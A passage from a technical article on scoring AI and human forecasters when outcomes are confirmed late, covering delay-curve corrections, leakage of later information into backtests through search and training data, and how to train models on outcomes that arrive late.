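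| 14 May | 12 | 21 | 27 | not yet known |
| 21 May | 20 | 35 | not yet known | not yet known |
| 28 May | 12 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

The evaluator works out how much the totals grow from one column to the next, each time using only the rows that have reached both columns:

1. From 7 to 14 days, the first three rows grow from 40 to 70, a factor of 1.75.
2. From 14 to 21 days, the first two rows grow from 35 to 45, a factor of about 1.29.
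3. From 21 to 28 days, the first row grows from 18 to 20, a factor of about 1.11.

Multiplying the unrounded factors gives 2.5, so a total after seven days should eventually grow to 2.5 times its size. *F*(7), the share known after seven days, is therefore 1 / 2.5 = 0.40, and the 12 known dismissals from 28 May imply an eventual total of 30.

A more obvious calculation, which uses every known dismissal in the table, overestimates *F*(7) because the 28 May row contains only fast disclosures. The evaluator could not yet have seen the slow ones. Of the 94 known dismissals, 52 became public within seven days, which gives an *F*(7) of 0.55. Dividing 12 by 0.55 gives about 22 dismissals instead of 30. Statisticians call this bias *right truncation*.

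*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that infected people took 3.49 days on average to develop symptoms, which rose to 4.69 days after correction for right truncation. The correction raised the implied quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring truncation can cut the estimated average delay by up to half, because so many cases are recent. A benchmark that adds more questions every month has the same problem.

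Adjusting for truncation works well in practice. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) compared delay estimates made during the pandemic with final ones based on complete records. The adjusted estimates were closer to the final ones than the unadjusted estimates were for infections with onset dates two to ten days earlier. It is simpler to use only groups old enough to be complete, like the 7 May row. When Johnson and colleagues tried this on German hospital data, their error score was only 4% worse than with the full triangle. Halving the past data made it 8% worse, and doubling it made it 6% better.

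Delays also depend on the day of the week. Crevecoeur and colleagues, working with European liability insurance, treat a weekend day as shorter than a weekday because fewer claims arrive. Johnson and colleagues estimated delays separately for each weekday, which improved their error score by 7%, more than any other variation they tried. An evaluator of company announcements could start by measuring delays in business days.

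Division becomes unreliable when *F* is close to zero. If only 10% of dismissals become public within two days and none has appeared by then, dividing gives an estimate of zero. *Chapter 9* of the guide to chainladder-python, an actuarial software package, describes the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which adds the events already reported to the number still expected. If about 25 dismissals are expected based on earlier groups, the estimate after two days is 0 + 25 × 0.90 = 22.5. The expected number should not come from the forecasters under test, because their forecasts would then help determine their scores.

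### Different delays for different events

A single delay curve can mislead if it mixes events that become public at different speeds. Suppose past data contain equal numbers of military strikes, all public within a week, and dismissals, 40% of them public within a week. The combined *F*(7) is 0.70. A new set of questions produces 10 strikes and 30 dismissals. After seven days, all 10 strikes and 12 of the dismissals are public, which is 55% of the events.

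| Method | Calculation | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|
| One combined curve | 22 / 0.70 | 31 |
| Separate curves | 10 / 1.00 + 12 / 0.40 | 40 |

Only the separate curves give the true total. The combined curve would also distort the corrected Brier scores by giving too much weight to strikes and too little to dismissals. A system good at predicting strikes would look better than it should.

Separate curves need enough data for each kind of event, and borrowing a general curve for rare events can make estimates worse. In the German data, the average reporting delay was 3.71 days for children under five and 5.88 days for adults aged 35 to 59. When Johnson and colleagues used the national delay curve for each age group instead of separate curves, the error score was 14% worse overall. For children under five it was 2.28 times as high, even though this group had the fewest cases and so seemed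 likely to benefit most from a borrowed curve. Their reports arrived faster than the national average, so estimates based on the national curve included many unreported cases that did not exist.

Delays can also depend on what happened. If companies quickly disclose the dismissal of a failing chief executive but delay news of a scandal, the early Yes answers will overrepresent the dismissals that were easiest to foresee. A curve based only on the type of event won't correct for this. An evaluator can check for this bias by comparing the forecasts for early and late confirmations in older, complete groups.

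### Setting the wait and reporting scores in the meantime

The delay curve also shows how long an evaluator needs to wait before uncorrected scores are safe to use. If unproved events count as No, the best report is *pF*, the probability that an event both happens and is public by the date of scoring. An honest forecaster who reports *p* will, on average, beat a rival who reports a fraction *d* less only if

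*F* > 1 − *d*/2.

Forecaster B's 0.12 is 60% below A's 0.30, so to rank A above B, *F* has to exceed 0.70, the level at which the two were tied on 11 June. To rank an honest forecaster above one who reports 0.27, which is 10% below 0.30, *F* has to exceed 0.95. In the May data, *F* is 0.90 after 21 days and 1 after 28, so the evaluator should wait 28 days.

Waiting for that precision is worthwhile only if there are enough questions. With 100 questions, the random variation in the score difference between forecasts of 0.30 and 0.27 is about three times the expected difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, has a 50-day wait for this reason. Bastani and colleagues found that they needed around 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably. Evaluators should wait until they have both enough questions and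 enough confirmations.

The following rule covers both the length of the wait and what to do when it ends:

1. Estimate *F* from comparable past events, with a correction for truncation and a separate curve for each kind of event whose delays differ.
2. Decide the smallest relative difference *d* between forecasters that the number of questions can reveal.
3. Set the wait to the shortest time after which *F* exceeds 1 − *d*/2 for the slowest kind of event in the set.
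4. Count the wait from the deadline, announce it before forecasting opens and publish all final scores on the same day.

Counting the wait from the deadline is cautious, because events from early in the window will have had longer to be confirmed. If one kind of event takes so long to confirm that it would delay scoring everything else, the evaluator can score it as a separate set.

Provisional scores are useful during the wait if readers can see how incomplete they are. ForecastBench adds systems to a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of their questions based on public data series have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on that leaderboard in July 2026. The institute describes the rankings as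 "not final" but expects them to be fairly stable. That is plausible because questions about a data series on a fixed date can resolve equally quickly to Yes or No. A preliminary leaderboard for questions about secret dismissals would be much less reliable.

Some recent work already gives readers part of what they need. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that its scores cover the 229 ForecastBench questions resolved as of 16 September. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses Metaculus probabilities from 11 August and question statuses checked on 19 August. It also states that its labels use the date Metaculus recorded each answer, not the earlier date of the event.

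A provisional report should add the share of questions still open and the estimated share of events already proved. For the board meetings of 28 May, it might read:

> **Provisional scores, 4 June 2026.** Of 100 questions, 12 have resolved Yes, none has resolved No and 88 are still open. In earlier groups, about 40% of dismissals became public within seven days. After correcting for this delay, we estimate Brier scores of 0.21 for Forecaster A and 0.24 for Forecaster B. If every open question resolved No, the scores would be 0.14 and 0.11, so the ranking could still change. We will publish final scores on 26 June.

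The corrected scores also need a margin of error. Johnson and colleagues estimated theirs by repeating the calculation as of earlier dates and comparing each result with the number of cases eventually reported. In their German data, the 95% ranges contained the true figure 96% of the time. They also judged every estimate against the data available 40 days later, so that older estimates did not look worse because more late reports had arrived. Benchmarks that compare models from different months should likewise score each set of questions after the same wait. Otherwise, a newer model that forecasts low will have an advantage because some events have not been confirmed yet.

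## Keeping later information out of a backtest

A backtest avoids the wait for late confirmations because the answers are already known when it starts, but evaluators have to keep those answers from the system under test. Later information can reach the system through the pages it retrieves, the way a search engine ranks those pages, and the model's training data.

### What a date filter lets through

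Many backtests let the system search the web but use the search engine's date filter to hide anything from after the as-of date. The filter relies on the date the engine has for a page, which can be years older than what the page now contains. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, give these examples:

| Question and as-of date | Page that passed the filter | Later information on the page |
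|---|---|---|
| Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? (11 November 2021) | A missile database first published in 2017 | Launches up to 2023, added in updates |
| The same question | An article from 2016 | A link to related news about a launch in December 2023 |
| Will another state join NATO before 2024? (18 November 2021) | A page marked as last updated in 2020 | Finland's accession in 2023 |
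| Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024? (7 October 2021) | A timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 | No war on the list |

Checking the date printed on the page would not have caught the NATO case, because that date was also wrong. The timeline is even harder to filter, because the clue is something missing from it.

To find out how common such pages are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used each question's opening date as the as-of date. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages through Google's filter. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. The model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4, where 0 means the page has nothing useful from after the as-of date, 3 means it has a major clue, and 4 means it reveals the answer.

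| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model's scores matched theirs on 76%, and most of the mismatches were off by one level. Leakage was more common for older as-of dates. On Google, about 46% of pages contained later information for as-of dates in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, presumably because older pages had had more time to change.

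The researchers then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b and asked it to forecast 93 questions that opened after its training data ended. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages. With only the pages scored 3 or 4, it was 0.10 (0.108 in the detailed results).

That drop probably exaggerates what happens in an ordinary backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones around them. A system doing its own search would have found about five leaky pages among more than seventy clean ones. The same model also judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way twice. But even a sixth of the drop would be larger than the 0.020 gap between the best language model and superforecasters in autumn 2025.

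### Search rankings and training data

A page that is correctly dated and unchanged since can still reach the system only because of later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned pages about US politics. The date filter limits which pages can appear, but today's engine still ranks them, and its ranking reflects which old pages turned out to matter.

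Removing suspicious pages can't solve this, because the pages themselves contain no later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts, or with a language model trained before the events in question. Both methods would probably find worse pages, so the backtest would understate what the system could have found at the time.

Training data are a separate problem that remains even when the system can't search. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff of a GPT-4o version released in August 2024. When asked, the model said it knew of no 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the meeting of 15 November. They caution that the model could have guessed the date, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November visit.

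A stated cutoff may also cover only the main stage of training, while the examples of preferred answers that developers add afterwards are more recent. A model's hidden instructions can also contain later information. According to Paleka and colleagues, the instructions for a Claude model with a cutoff of November 2024 reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards.

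### Why resolution time is the wrong boundary

Even with a reliable cutoff, an evaluator has to decide which questions fall after it. Most evaluators compare the cutoff with the date each question resolved. For example, in *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023," which resolved on 1 January 2024, a valid test for a model with a cutoff before the end of 2023.

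As in the Halvern case, the answer may already have been public before the recorded resolution date. Training data up to 6 April 2026 could have included reports that US forces had entered Iran, although Polymarket's contract on this resolved only on 9 April. Similarly, in *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark that replays 300 resolved questions, a report on a race in Monaco appeared on the last day that the system was allowed to search, before the question's recorded resolution date. The developers kept the question and reported it individually, because deleting questions after seeing the models' answers would change what the score measures.

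The boundary also fails when the answer is almost certain but not yet final. Suppose a backtest asks for a forecast as of 1 January 2023 on an event with a 12% chance of happening that year, spread evenly over the months. The question resolves after the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 1 December, but that data already covers eleven months in which the event didn't happen. The remaining chance is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1%. If the event doesn't happen in December either, the squared error is 0.0144 for the January forecast of 12% and about 0.0001 for the model's forecast of 1%.

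A filter based on verification time avoids both errors:

1. Set the as-of date no earlier than the model's training cutoff plus a safety margin.
2. Keep a question only if no public evidence had settled it by the as-of date.
3. Let the system retrieve only what was public before the as-of date.

Removing questions whose answers a model could have seen in training can bias a backtest if the forecasts are dated before the training cutoff. Suppose 30 of 100 companies dismiss their chief executives in May and announce it immediately, 15 of them by 15 May. An evaluator wants forecasts as of 1 May from a model trained on data up to 15 May, and removes the 15 questions whose answers the model could have seen. Of the 85 left, 15 (18%) resolve Yes, so a well-calibrated forecast of 30% looks much too high. If the as-of date is 15 May, the same 85 questions are a fair test, because anyone forecasting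 that day could see which companies had already made an announcement, and a well-calibrated forecast for the rest is 18%.

For a model with a cutoff of 1 April, this filter would keep the Halvern question with an as-of date of 30 May, because the dismissal was still secret. *OracleProto* also treats an outcome that is settled but not public as a legitimate thing to forecast. The filter also keeps questions that are practically decided on the as-of date. These questions are easy but fair, because every forecaster had the same evidence. Comparing the system's forecast with the market price on that date shows whether the system added anything.

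*FutureSim* (2026), which replays news to AI agents in order, uses a filter of this kind. Its developers ask models with web search to answer each question and find the earliest date when public evidence made the answer certain. They drop the question if the model's answer is right and that date falls before their test period, which begins on 1 January 2026. One question in the set asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, which an election can settle before the ceremony.

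The developers also drop questions that models still get wrong with full web access in April 2026, because the recorded answer may be mistaken. This is sensible quality control, but it probably also removes questions whose answers were confirmed late or are hard to find. A benchmark filtered this way provides little evidence of how models perform on such questions.

### Why scores before and after a cutoff can't reveal leakage

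Evaluators who suspect that a model has memorised outcomes usually compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they conclude that it has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie argue that this comparison can't establish that, because a backtest score combines forecasting skill, leakage and *recency*, the legitimate advantage of fresh background knowledge, which is greatest near the cutoff and fades as that knowledge goes stale.

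Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it. All of the following explanations fit:

| Explanation for the better early score | Score before the cutoff without leakage | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Only fresher knowledge | 0.12 | 0 |
| Half fresher knowledge, half leakage | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Only leakage | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The scores give no reason to prefer one row over another. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the leakage could be anything from zero to 1 minus the observed score, which is 0.88 here. Adding more questions makes the 0.12 more precise but doesn't narrow the range. Equal scores on both sides don't rule out leakage either, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have offset the extra difficulty.

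Zhang and Stadie also show that the check fails on real models. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. An auditor would normally read that as leakage. When they restricted all five models to the same few months of 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less, and none was statistically significant. The gaps had depended on the length of the period each test covered.

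That argument holds only if the stated cutoffs are roughly right and the outcomes were not public long before they resolved. The common period supports the first assumption, because a model trained on data newer than its stated cutoff should have stood out, but it is weaker evidence for the second.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model needn't remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. At *w* = 0 the model has learned nothing, and at *w* = 1 it knows the answer. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error. Since the Brier score squares the error, an honest score of *b*₀ becomes (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The improvement due to leakage, which they call *inflation*, is therefore

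*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*).

An honest forecast of 0.20 for Lind's departure scores 0.64. If the model has half absorbed the news, *w* is 0.5 and its forecast rises to 0.60, which scores 0.16. The inflation is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.48, or 75% of the gain from having the full answer. With *w* = 0.3, the inflation would be 51% of that gain.

If the forecast made without leaked information had been 0.90, its score would have been 0.01, so even perfect knowledge of the outcome could have improved it by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes that surprised people, and the share of leaked questions is a poor measure of how much leakage improved the score. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, so it would not hold if the training data contained a false rumour.

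### Two ways to measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie propose two estimators, each of which brings in something that the backtest scores alone don't contain.

One test for leakage uses a known training cutoff. A model's performance without leakage should change gradually from week to week, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The evaluator therefore estimates the score just before and just after the cutoff, and treats a sudden jump as leakage. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity*. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, so estimating leakage on questions from two years earlier requires stronger assumptions.

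The other method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the model with a second one that can't have seen the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's score worsens from 0.12 to 0.18 across its cutoff, while the clean model's goes from 0.17 to 0.21 on the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.04 measures the effect of fresher knowledge, so the other 0.02 of the suspect model's 0.06 change is leakage, and its corrected early score is 0.14. The clean model can be worse overall, but its knowledge has to go stale at the same rate as the suspect model's. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055 because the two were poorly matched.

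### The planted-leakage experiment

To test the estimators against a known truth, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the same Qwen model on about 95 million tokens. The training text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They left the outcomes in the documents for one copy and removed them for the other. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents, and all the questions resolved before an invented cutoff in April 2026.

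Leakage, measured in Brier score, rose steadily with the number of documents. It was indistinguishable from zero with no documents, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model seems to have learned less from the documents.

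The jump at the invented cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other copy. The method therefore detected the leak at the right date, but overstated its size, since the true average gain on the treated questions was 0.024. This is largely because the method can't distinguish early scores that are too good from late scores that are too bad, and the copy's late scores were too bad. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the copy learned to lower all its probabilities by about nine percentage points. This did little harm to its scores before the cutoff, where few answers were Yes, but made them worse by 0.028 afterwards, where 36% were Yes.

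### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two other companies' models for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. They also ran the difference-in-differences test on five models that had looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison, and found no significant leakage. These results don't rule out smaller leaks, because the tests could reliably detect only leaks larger than about 0.05 to 0.11, and would have missed most of the leaks planted in the experiment.

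They found one exception. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so these can't contain leaked answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts from two related OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% range of 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates where no model had a cutoff, so the result is good evidence of some leakage near that date but not of its exact size.

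In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034. The comparison models had training data up to January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide the leak. An archive of old live forecasts is a better reference than a newer model with a similar cutoff.

### Why the jump can be too small

The jump also shrinks when the dates attached to a question don't match when the information spread. Some outcomes are *quasi-resolved* at the cutoff, meaning that the question resolves later but text from before the cutoff already makes the answer fairly clear. Zhang and Stadie's examples are an election with decisive polls and a lawsuit after closing arguments. The model does well on these questions even though they are supposed to be hard. *Ingestion lag* affects outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff. News of them has had little time to be copied, discussed and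 collected for training, so the model may not have absorbed them.

Suppose leakage improves the Brier score by 0.06, from 0.18 to 0.12, whenever a model has fully absorbed an outcome. If only half the outcomes from the month before the cutoff reached the training data, the average score for that month is 0.15. If the training data already answered a third of the questions from the month after the cutoff, the average for that month is 0.16. An evaluator who compares the two months sees a difference of only 0.01 and wrongly concludes that there is almost no leakage.

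Sorting questions by verification time instead of resolution time would put outcomes that were already public at the cutoff on the correct side of it, such as the Halvern dismissal when the cutoff is 5 June. It wouldn't help with decisive polls, which aren't proof, or with ingestion lag. Shifting the assumed cutoff by a month isn't enough either, because the training data cover the weeks around it too thinly. A clear jump is still evidence of leakage, but its absence doesn't show that a backtest is clean.

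### Freezing the evidence

Preventing leakage is better than estimating it afterwards. For retrieved pages, the most direct method is to save them before the outcome is known. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the forecasting company's agents research questions in advance and store 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each one. Later systems search only that collection. A set of 1,500 questions requires about 15 million pages.

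Even when the pages are frozen, a model can still use what it learned in training. FutureSearch says current models can be backtested only on the last few months, and that going back a year would mean using an older generation of models. No one can freeze the web retroactively, so the evaluator must choose the questions early. The search ranking must be frozen too. According to El Lahib and colleagues, an earlier FutureSearch system used live Google results to rank its saved pages, which brings back the "wuhan" problem even though the pages themselves contain no later information.

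An evaluator can save that effort by using an existing archive. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket contracts against 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Every search checks each post's creation time against the as-of date. All nine models tested predate the test period, which keeps the outcomes out of their training data. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, with the largest gain for Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. Access made forecasts worse on questions about which song would top the US charts, because the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence.

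The way Ye and colleagues chose their 216 contracts weakens the result. A model searched the archive as of each contract's closing date and scored how well the posts supported the outcome that turned out to be right. They kept only contracts with strong evidence, so questions on which Reddit had been misleading were less likely to be included. They also balanced the answers, so 49% of the selected contracts resolved Yes, compared with 17% of the resolved contracts they started from. A forecaster who gave every contract a 17% chance would get a Brier score of about 0.14 on the full collection but 0.35 on the selected one, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

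The as-of date is also a weakness. Ye and colleagues set it to one day before the contract closed or to the end of the archive, whichever came first. A contract can stay open after the result is known, and they note that an agent that finds the right thread on subjects such as sports and awards "can read the answer back". The archive's early end reduces this problem, because it put the as-of date at least 23 days before closing for half the contracts. It would have been safer to count back from when the result became verifiable than from when the contract closed.

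### Checking the date of each claim

Other researchers let the system search freely, then check the information it uses. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasoning into single claims and look up when each first became public knowledge. Their system discards claims that became public after the as-of date, searches again for replacements and makes a final forecast from the claims that pass.

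Leakage here means the share of the reasoning behind a forecast that came from later information, with claims weighted by how far they moved the forecast. With ordinary date-filtered search, leakage was between 4.7% and 13.1% for three models. Checking the claims cut it by 83% to 89%, while accuracy (1 minus the Brier score) fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, date-filtered search still produced 17% to 19% leakage, nearly all of which must have come from the pages the search returned.

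A check of this kind can only examine what the model writes down. A model that remembers the outcome could cite only old polls and still use that memory to choose which ones to rely on. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a related check, in which a model searches very confident, correct forecasts for signs of foreknowledge, such as a future event described in the past tense. This is useful for finding leaks, but deleting the flagged forecasts would remove only successes and make the remaining score too pessimistic.

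*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model to avoid using later evidence, instead of checking its claims afterwards. The model gets no credit for a good prediction until none of its sampled answers uses evidence from after the as-of date. On three tasks, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The drawback is that the evaluator tests a retrained model, not the one people use. *TEMPO* also sets the as-of date to the day the result became publicly determinable and allows information from that day, which could include the answer. Ending the allowed period a day earlier would prevent this.

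All these methods depend on finding out when a page or claim became public, which is often impossible. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date 5,565 pieces of evidence in a fact-checking benchmark. They found no date for 19% of them, and for another 40% they found only the date when an archive saved the page. An archived copy from before the as-of date proves that the page existed by then, but a later copy doesn't show whether it did, because the page could have been online for years before it was saved.

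Lu and Setiawan kept only evidence that they could show was old enough, which left 54% of the claims in one part of the data with no evidence. Accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher without the restriction, but they attribute only 3.1 of those points to hindsight and the rest to the legitimate but undatable evidence that the filter removed. A strict filter can therefore make a system look worse than it would have been at the time, and comparing strict and loose filters overstates the effect of hindsight.

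| Method | Later information in pages | Later information in training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen web pages | Blocked, if the ranking is frozen too | Not addressed | Thousands of pages saved per question, before the outcome |
| Replayed markets | Blocked by the date of each post | Avoided only by using older models | Narrow sources and questions |
| Checking each claim's date | Reduced | Reduced where the model writes it down | Extra searches, and loss of undated evidence |
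| Live test | Blocked until the answer is public | Blocked | Waiting for outcomes |

### What live tests cure

A live test collects forecasts before anyone can know the answer, so neither search nor training data can reveal it. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models with full access to web search to forecast each of the 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup, while the tournament was under way. They supplied team files that covered only matches already played, required every forecast before kick-off, and fixed the questions and scoring for each match before calling the models.

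The models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches on average, compared with 64.4% for always backing the bookmaker's favourite. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested four models on the same matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Two independent live tests that agree are more convincing than a backtest in which a model beats the market, because leaked information can't explain their result.

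This method produces a small and narrow sample. After 39 days and 4,494 predictions, Wang and colleagues could not say with confidence which model was best. The leading model finished first in only 54% of simulated repeats of the tournament. Nobody can run the same test on next year's models either, because their training data will probably include reports of the final.

Football also avoids the problems of delayed confirmation, because event time, verification time and resolution time are almost the same. A live question about a boardroom decision still needs a confirmation period and a default answer, because asking it before the deadline doesn't make proof available sooner or settle what counts as proof.

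Even live tests can leak answers if they use resolution time to decide which questions to keep. In the original ForecastBench design, Karger and colleagues draw up the questions ten days before forecasts are due and leave out any that have resolved. A question whose answer was public but not yet recorded would stay in the set, and a model with web access could look up the answer. Live tests therefore need to remove forecasts made after verification time, just as backtests do.

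Disputed answers also remain disputed. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score forecasts by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, which usually moves towards the truth. The crowd forecast would have moved the wrong way for the contract on US forces entering Iran, whose price was 0.002 on 8 April 2026, the day before it resolved Yes. Against that price, a forecast of 0.335 would have had a provisional score of 0.11 and a forecast of 0.002 a perfect score of zero, but the official answer reversed that ranking the next day.

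## Rewarding a model for outcomes that are confirmed late

Late confirmations can distort a model's training as well as its scores. If a developer rewards a model for predicting that Lind will stay at Halvern, and learns a week later that Lind had already been dismissed, the training has already made the model slightly more likely to give such dismissals a low probability.

### Training on real outcomes

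*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) turns news into training rewards using two separate language models. The *predictor*, which is the model in training, reads news published up to a cutoff and gives the probability that an event will happen by a later date. The *resolver*, a fixed copy of Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the predictor can't earn a reward by writing something persuasive.

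The reward is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.70 scores −0.36, 0.30 scores −1.20 and 0.001 scores −6.9. Like the Brier score, the log score is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The predictor writes four answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the average of the four more likely.

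Turtel and colleagues set an event's resolution time to the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome. This is close to verification time, because it depends on when evidence appeared. The resolution time for Lind's dismissal would be 3 June. A resolver that mistook this for the departure date would wrongly answer Yes when asked whether Lind would leave in June.

The training set has 5,120 questions generated from news, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The tests use later forecasts on 500 more generated questions and 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus.

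| Brier score | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large, without this training | 0.211 | 0.226 |

Before training, the smaller model did barely better on the Metaculus questions than always answering 50%. Training also halved its calibration error.

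The method grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with a Brier score reward, then added 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from their best model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The model saw each question once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it use knowledge of later events. It received each outcome immediately after the event, which is possible only with historical data. In live training, a forecast about Lind could not have been rewarded until 3 June.

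More recent systems use each outcome for more training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. One event wrongly marked No therefore mislabels about four tasks. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to train a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast.

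### Counting silence as No

In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 boards that met on 28 May dismissed their chief executives, but only 12 of the dismissals were public by 4 June. Suppose a developer trains a model on 4 June and counts the other 88 cases as No.

If *p* is the true probability of a dismissal and *F* is the share of dismissals proved so far, the probability that a case is labelled Yes is *pF*. Under strictly proper scoring rules such as the Brier and log scores, a forecast of *pF* therefore gets the best expected score, whether or not the label is right. With *p* = 0.30 and *F* = 0.40, that forecast is 0.12, so training would make the model forecast like Forecaster B, who had the worse score once all the dismissals were known.

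Advertising companies have faced this problem for years because they need to predict *conversions*, such as purchases after a click, and some customers take weeks to buy. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% came after more than two weeks. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity for advertising, where the conversion rate after a short wait equals the rate over the full period multiplied by the share of conversions that have arrived by then.

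Early labels can't distinguish an outcome that rarely happens from one that is slow to become public. If military strikes and dismissals each have a 30% chance of happening, but all strikes become public within a week and only 40% of dismissals do, a model trained on labels assigned after a week will learn to forecast 30% for strikes and 12% for dismissals. The forecast for dismissals is too low because it also reflects how slowly they become public.

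### Dropping the unproved cases

The developer could instead train only on cases with a confirmed answer. On 4 June those are the 12 proved dismissals, so always forecasting 100% would score best. Vernade and colleagues describe this failure in *bandit* algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options and learn from the rewards. If an algorithm counts a choice only when its reward arrives, and only successes send a signal, every option's average reward stays at 1 and the algorithm can't compare them.

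Usually some Nos can be confirmed too. If *G* is the share of Nos confirmed so far, the best forecast after dropping the rest is

*pF* / [*pF* + (1 − *p*)*G*].

This equals *p* only if *F* = *G*, meaning that Yes and No are equally easy to confirm. With *p* = 0.30, *F* = 0.90 and *G* = 0.60, it is 0.39.

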